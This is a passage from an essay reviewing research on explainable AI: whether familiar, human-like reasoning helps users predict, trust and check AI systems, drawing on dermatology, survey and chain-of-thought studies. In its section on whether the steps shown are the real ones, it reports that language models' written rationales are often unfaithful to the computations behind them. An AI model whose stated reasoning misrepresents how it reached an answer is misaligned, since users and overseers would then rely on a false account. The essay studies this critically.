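Even when the highlighting was fully correct, many people's predictions stayed near chance, and only about a quarter of people identified the pattern the AI used. Some predicted well but described a pattern the AI didn't use. People's ratings of the explanations, which included how well they felt they understood the AI, matched their scores only when the highlighting was fully correct. Users of a real system usually can't check whether its explanations are correct, so they can't tell when to trust their sense of understanding it.

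Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of the explanations, not their familiarity. Their results show that the feeling and the ability do not always match, but not that familiar steps cause the mismatch. Familiar steps plausibly do cause it sometimes, because a reader who recognises the first step may assume the rest. In the credit card interviews described earlier, some people treated anything that seemed to fit their first interpretation as confirmation of it.

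### Whether the steps shown are the real ones

DiagramNet calculates with the murmur shapes it displays, though they may contribute little to its diagnosis. It is less certain that a language model uses the reasoning it writes. That reasoning often reads like a person thinking aloud, so readers naturally assume that each step leads to the next as it would for a person.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested that assumption in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. They took the models' written reasoning on 15 simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. People were right 29% of the time,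 compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Deleting the sentence that had already given the distance made no difference to it.

That result is less strange than it looks because the distance also appeared in the problem, so the model could still get it from there. Deletion identifies the sentences a model needs, but a sentence can be relevant without being necessary. The test also concerned later sentences, not the final answer. The result still shows that educated readers can't reliably tell how one part of the text shaped another.

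Keswani and colleagues accept that stated reasoning can mislead. They cite Barez and others, who reported in 2025 that language models' rationales are "frequently unfaithful" to the computations behind them. They have the same doubt about models trained on written principles, because a model may cite a principle that did not influence its decision.

They reply that cognitive alignment requires faithful explanations by definition, so a familiar but false account doesn't qualify. This protects the argument, but it also means the argument can't support trusting a language model because its reasoning sounds human, unless someone has verified that the reasoning produced the answer.

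### What people say they want

Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary AI systems. One couldn't accurately explain its decisions. Another explained them accurately, but its reasoning could feel "unfamiliar or foreign". The third also explained them accurately, and its designers had made it reason like "a thoughtful, informed person".

Most participants (86.6%) said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system if all three were equally accurate. This was easy to agree with, since one situation was enough. When asked about 16 specific uses, a statistically significant majority chose human-like reasoning for five, including moral advice, allocating scarce medical resources, bail decisions and choosing military targets. People tended to prefer the unfamiliar but explained reasoning for software faults, investment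 risk and card fraud. They leaned towards the system that couldn't explain itself for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

These answers are weak evidence about comprehension, because participants saw no reasoning and had no system to predict. The descriptions also favoured one option, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful". And "a thoughtful, informed person" may not reason the way the participant does.

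In a later question that separates preference from comprehension more directly, participants ranked systems for allocating kidneys and for choosing whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable crash. Some systems were described as easy to understand. Among these, participants generally ranked human-like reasoning above machine reasoning, so their preference must have had some source besides ease of understanding. They may have wanted life-and-death decisions made for reasons they endorse. The wording may also have influenced them, because it described the machine's reasoning as very different from what they would want to use.

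Keswani and colleagues argue that some people may trust an AI to act for them in high-stakes situations only if it reasons like a human, and that developers should be able to build such an AI for them. They don't claim that human-like reasoning is always best. The survey gives their argument some support.

### The dermatologists

One study they cite, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), compared the reasons of real users with those of a real AI. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues trained a system to look for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns and white lines. If it found at least two features of melanoma, it diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Otherwise it diagnosed a nevus, or mole.

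In the study, 116 clinicians first diagnosed images alone and gave their reasons, then worked with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with both its diagnoses and its reasons. Their average accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses, and 73.2% when its reasons were added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The reasons did raise the clinicians' trust in the AI by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

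To see whether familiar reasons earned more trust, the researchers measured the overlap between each clinician's reasons and the AI's:

overlap = 2 × (reasons on both lists) / (total length of the two lists)

If a clinician lists two features, the AI lists three, and they have one in common, the overlap is 2 / 5 = 0.4. When the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks of the trust ratings. The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for moles.

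A likely explanation for the result for moles is that one of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had given "melanoma simulator", a mole that resembles a melanoma, as the reason for most mole diagnoses. The AI learned to do the same, and many of the clinicians disagreed with it.

No group saw reasons in an unfamiliar form, so the increase in trust may come from having any explanation. The clinicians also never had to predict the AI's answers. The later eye-tracking study has the same two gaps. Dermatologists' diagnostic accuracy did rise from 79.9% to 82.7% when they saw reasons, perhaps because the researchers had improved the AI and showed only its most confident reason. But the dermatologists were also seeing each image for the second time. Even if the reasons caused the improvement, the dermatologists may not have understood the AI's reasoning, since doctors can diagnose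 better just by following a good AI.

Keswani and colleagues draw on several other studies. Summerville and others found that people were more willing to delegate medical decisions to an AI that seemed to make decisions the way they would. Corti and others found that physicians liked explanations that mirrored their own thinking. The study that comes closest to measuring comprehension is by Bobek and others, who found that experts struggled to interpret explanations that didn't follow the practices of their field.

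| Study | What the researchers measured | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by Keswani and colleagues | Choices between imaginary systems | Preference |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Trust, confidence and diagnostic accuracy | Trust |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy and eye movements | Performance and effort |
| Summerville and others | Willingness to trust and delegate | Trust |
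| Corti and others | Physicians' opinions of explanations | Preference |
| Bobek and others | Experts' interpretations of explanations | Partly understanding |

### Agreeing too easily

If people trust an AI more when its reasons are familiar, they may also trust its wrong answers more. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong answers in 63% of cases when they didn't see its reasons and 67.9% when they did. That difference could be due to chance.

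*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a larger effect. In one phase of the experiment, participants had crucial information about personality fit that they knew the AI lacked, so they had good reason to overrule it at times. Seeing even a brief version of the AI's reasoning made them give their own knowledge less weight. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one.

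That experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning, so it can't show whether familiar reasoning is worse than unfamiliar reasoning. Familiar reasoning may be better because it is easier to check. A dermatologist who reads "grey patterns" can look for them and reject the diagnosis if they aren't there, but she can't easily check a reason that means nothing to her. The answer may also depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments with visual puzzles and questions from a law school admission test, and concludes that no single form of AI support suits every task.

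### Losing what the AI could add

An AI that copies its users' reasoning may give a weaker second opinion. The 2024 dermatology paper acknowledges that guiding an AI towards human reasons may reduce its ability to find patterns that people don't notice, but argues that reasons doctors can verify matter more in melanoma diagnosis.

The guided system was about as accurate as an ordinary network (81% against 80%), which fits Keswani and colleagues' view that human-like reasoning needn't reduce accuracy. But similar accuracy doesn't show whether the guided system misses the same cancers as dermatologists. That would require comparing its errors with theirs, case by case.

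Keswani and colleagues' standard of unhurried reasoning would exclude hasty mistakes, and they would also let users mark habits they want the AI to avoid. Neither measure would remove a false belief that survives careful thought. The programmer could think carefully about .gitignore and still conclude that it hides her passwords from the agent. Many people in the survey seem to want help with such errors, since more than half rated it essential or very desirable for an AI to correct their systematic mistakes.

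### Experts who reason differently

Experts may not share a way of reasoning that an AI could copy. When two clinicians in the 2024 study explained the same image, their reasons overlapped by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. The AI's reasoning was therefore about as familiar to each clinician as a colleague's, but colleagues' reasons differed considerably.

A designer could fit the system to each user, as CoExplain does with small decision trees, but this is harder when a whole hospital shares one AI. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an approximate match may be enough. They cite research in which military medics would delegate decisions to colleagues who tolerated more or less personal risk than they did, within professional limits. However, medics who ignored group membership often wouldn't delegate to a colleague who favored their own group. This suggests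 which differences people will accept in a delegate, but people can refuse to delegate to a colleague whose reasoning they understand perfectly.

### An experiment that could settle it

Two studies from 2026 come close to testing this directly. Baer and colleagues had people predict the AI's answers and kept the format of the explanations constant, but they varied correctness rather than familiarity. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares rule-based with weight-based explanations and breaks down its results by how people reasoned. In a mushroom task with explanations visible, people who checked thresholds one by one correctly predicted 74.6% of the AI's answers, while people who made rough calculations predicted 64.6%. But the people who checked thresholds may just be more careful, and rules and weights also look different on the screen.

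A cleaner experiment would create familiarity by teaching people a way of reasoning. Researchers could invent a plant and teach people to judge whether a specimen is poisonous. Half would learn a checklist, examining features in order and stopping at the first danger sign. The others would learn to give each feature points and add them up. The researchers would design both methods to be right equally often. Each person would then work with an AI that uses one of the two methods, chosen at random.

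| | The AI uses the checklist | The AI uses points |
|---|---|---|
| The user learned the checklist | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
| The user learned points | Unfamiliar | Familiar |

Each method would appear once as familiar and once as unfamiliar, so a difference in difficulty between the methods wouldn't distort the comparison. The explanations would have the same layout, length and number of steps. They would also be faithful, because the AI would be a short program that carries out exactly the steps it displays.

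The first outcome would be forward simulation, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for working well with an AI. People with a familiar AI could score well by judging the plant themselves and ignoring the explanations, so the researchers could give both AIs the same quirk, such as ignoring leaf colour in tall plants. Only people who had learned from the explanations would correctly predict the AI's answers in those cases.

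The second outcome would be error detection. In some cases the AI would misread a measurement, and the mistake would be visible in its steps. The score should be the percentage of wrong conclusions a person rejects minus the percentage of right ones they reject. Someone who rejects 70% of the wrong conclusions and 40% of the right ones scores 30, while someone who rejects 60% and 10% scores 50, despite catching fewer errors.

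Participants would also rate how well they understood the AI, and the researchers would time them. The possible results have different meanings:

| With familiar reasoning, people | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Predict the quirk better and catch more errors | Familiarity improves understanding |
| Predict the quirk better but catch fewer errors | They learn how the AI works but check it less |
| Do no better, but finish faster | Familiarity only saves effort |
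| Do no better, but rate their understanding higher | Familiarity produces a false sense of understanding |

If scores varied as much as they did with perfect highlighting in Baer and colleagues' study, the experiment would need about 90 people shown familiar reasoning and 90 shown unfamiliar reasoning to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. To detect a difference of five points, it would need about 350 people in each group.

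Half an hour of training is a weak substitute for years of practice, so a null result would not be conclusive. Researchers could follow up with dermatologists, some of whom describe lesions with metaphors and others with plain geometric terms, by giving both groups the same AI's reasons in each vocabulary. This would test only the effect of familiar language. Testing familiar reasoning steps would require specialists who work through a diagnosis in different ways.
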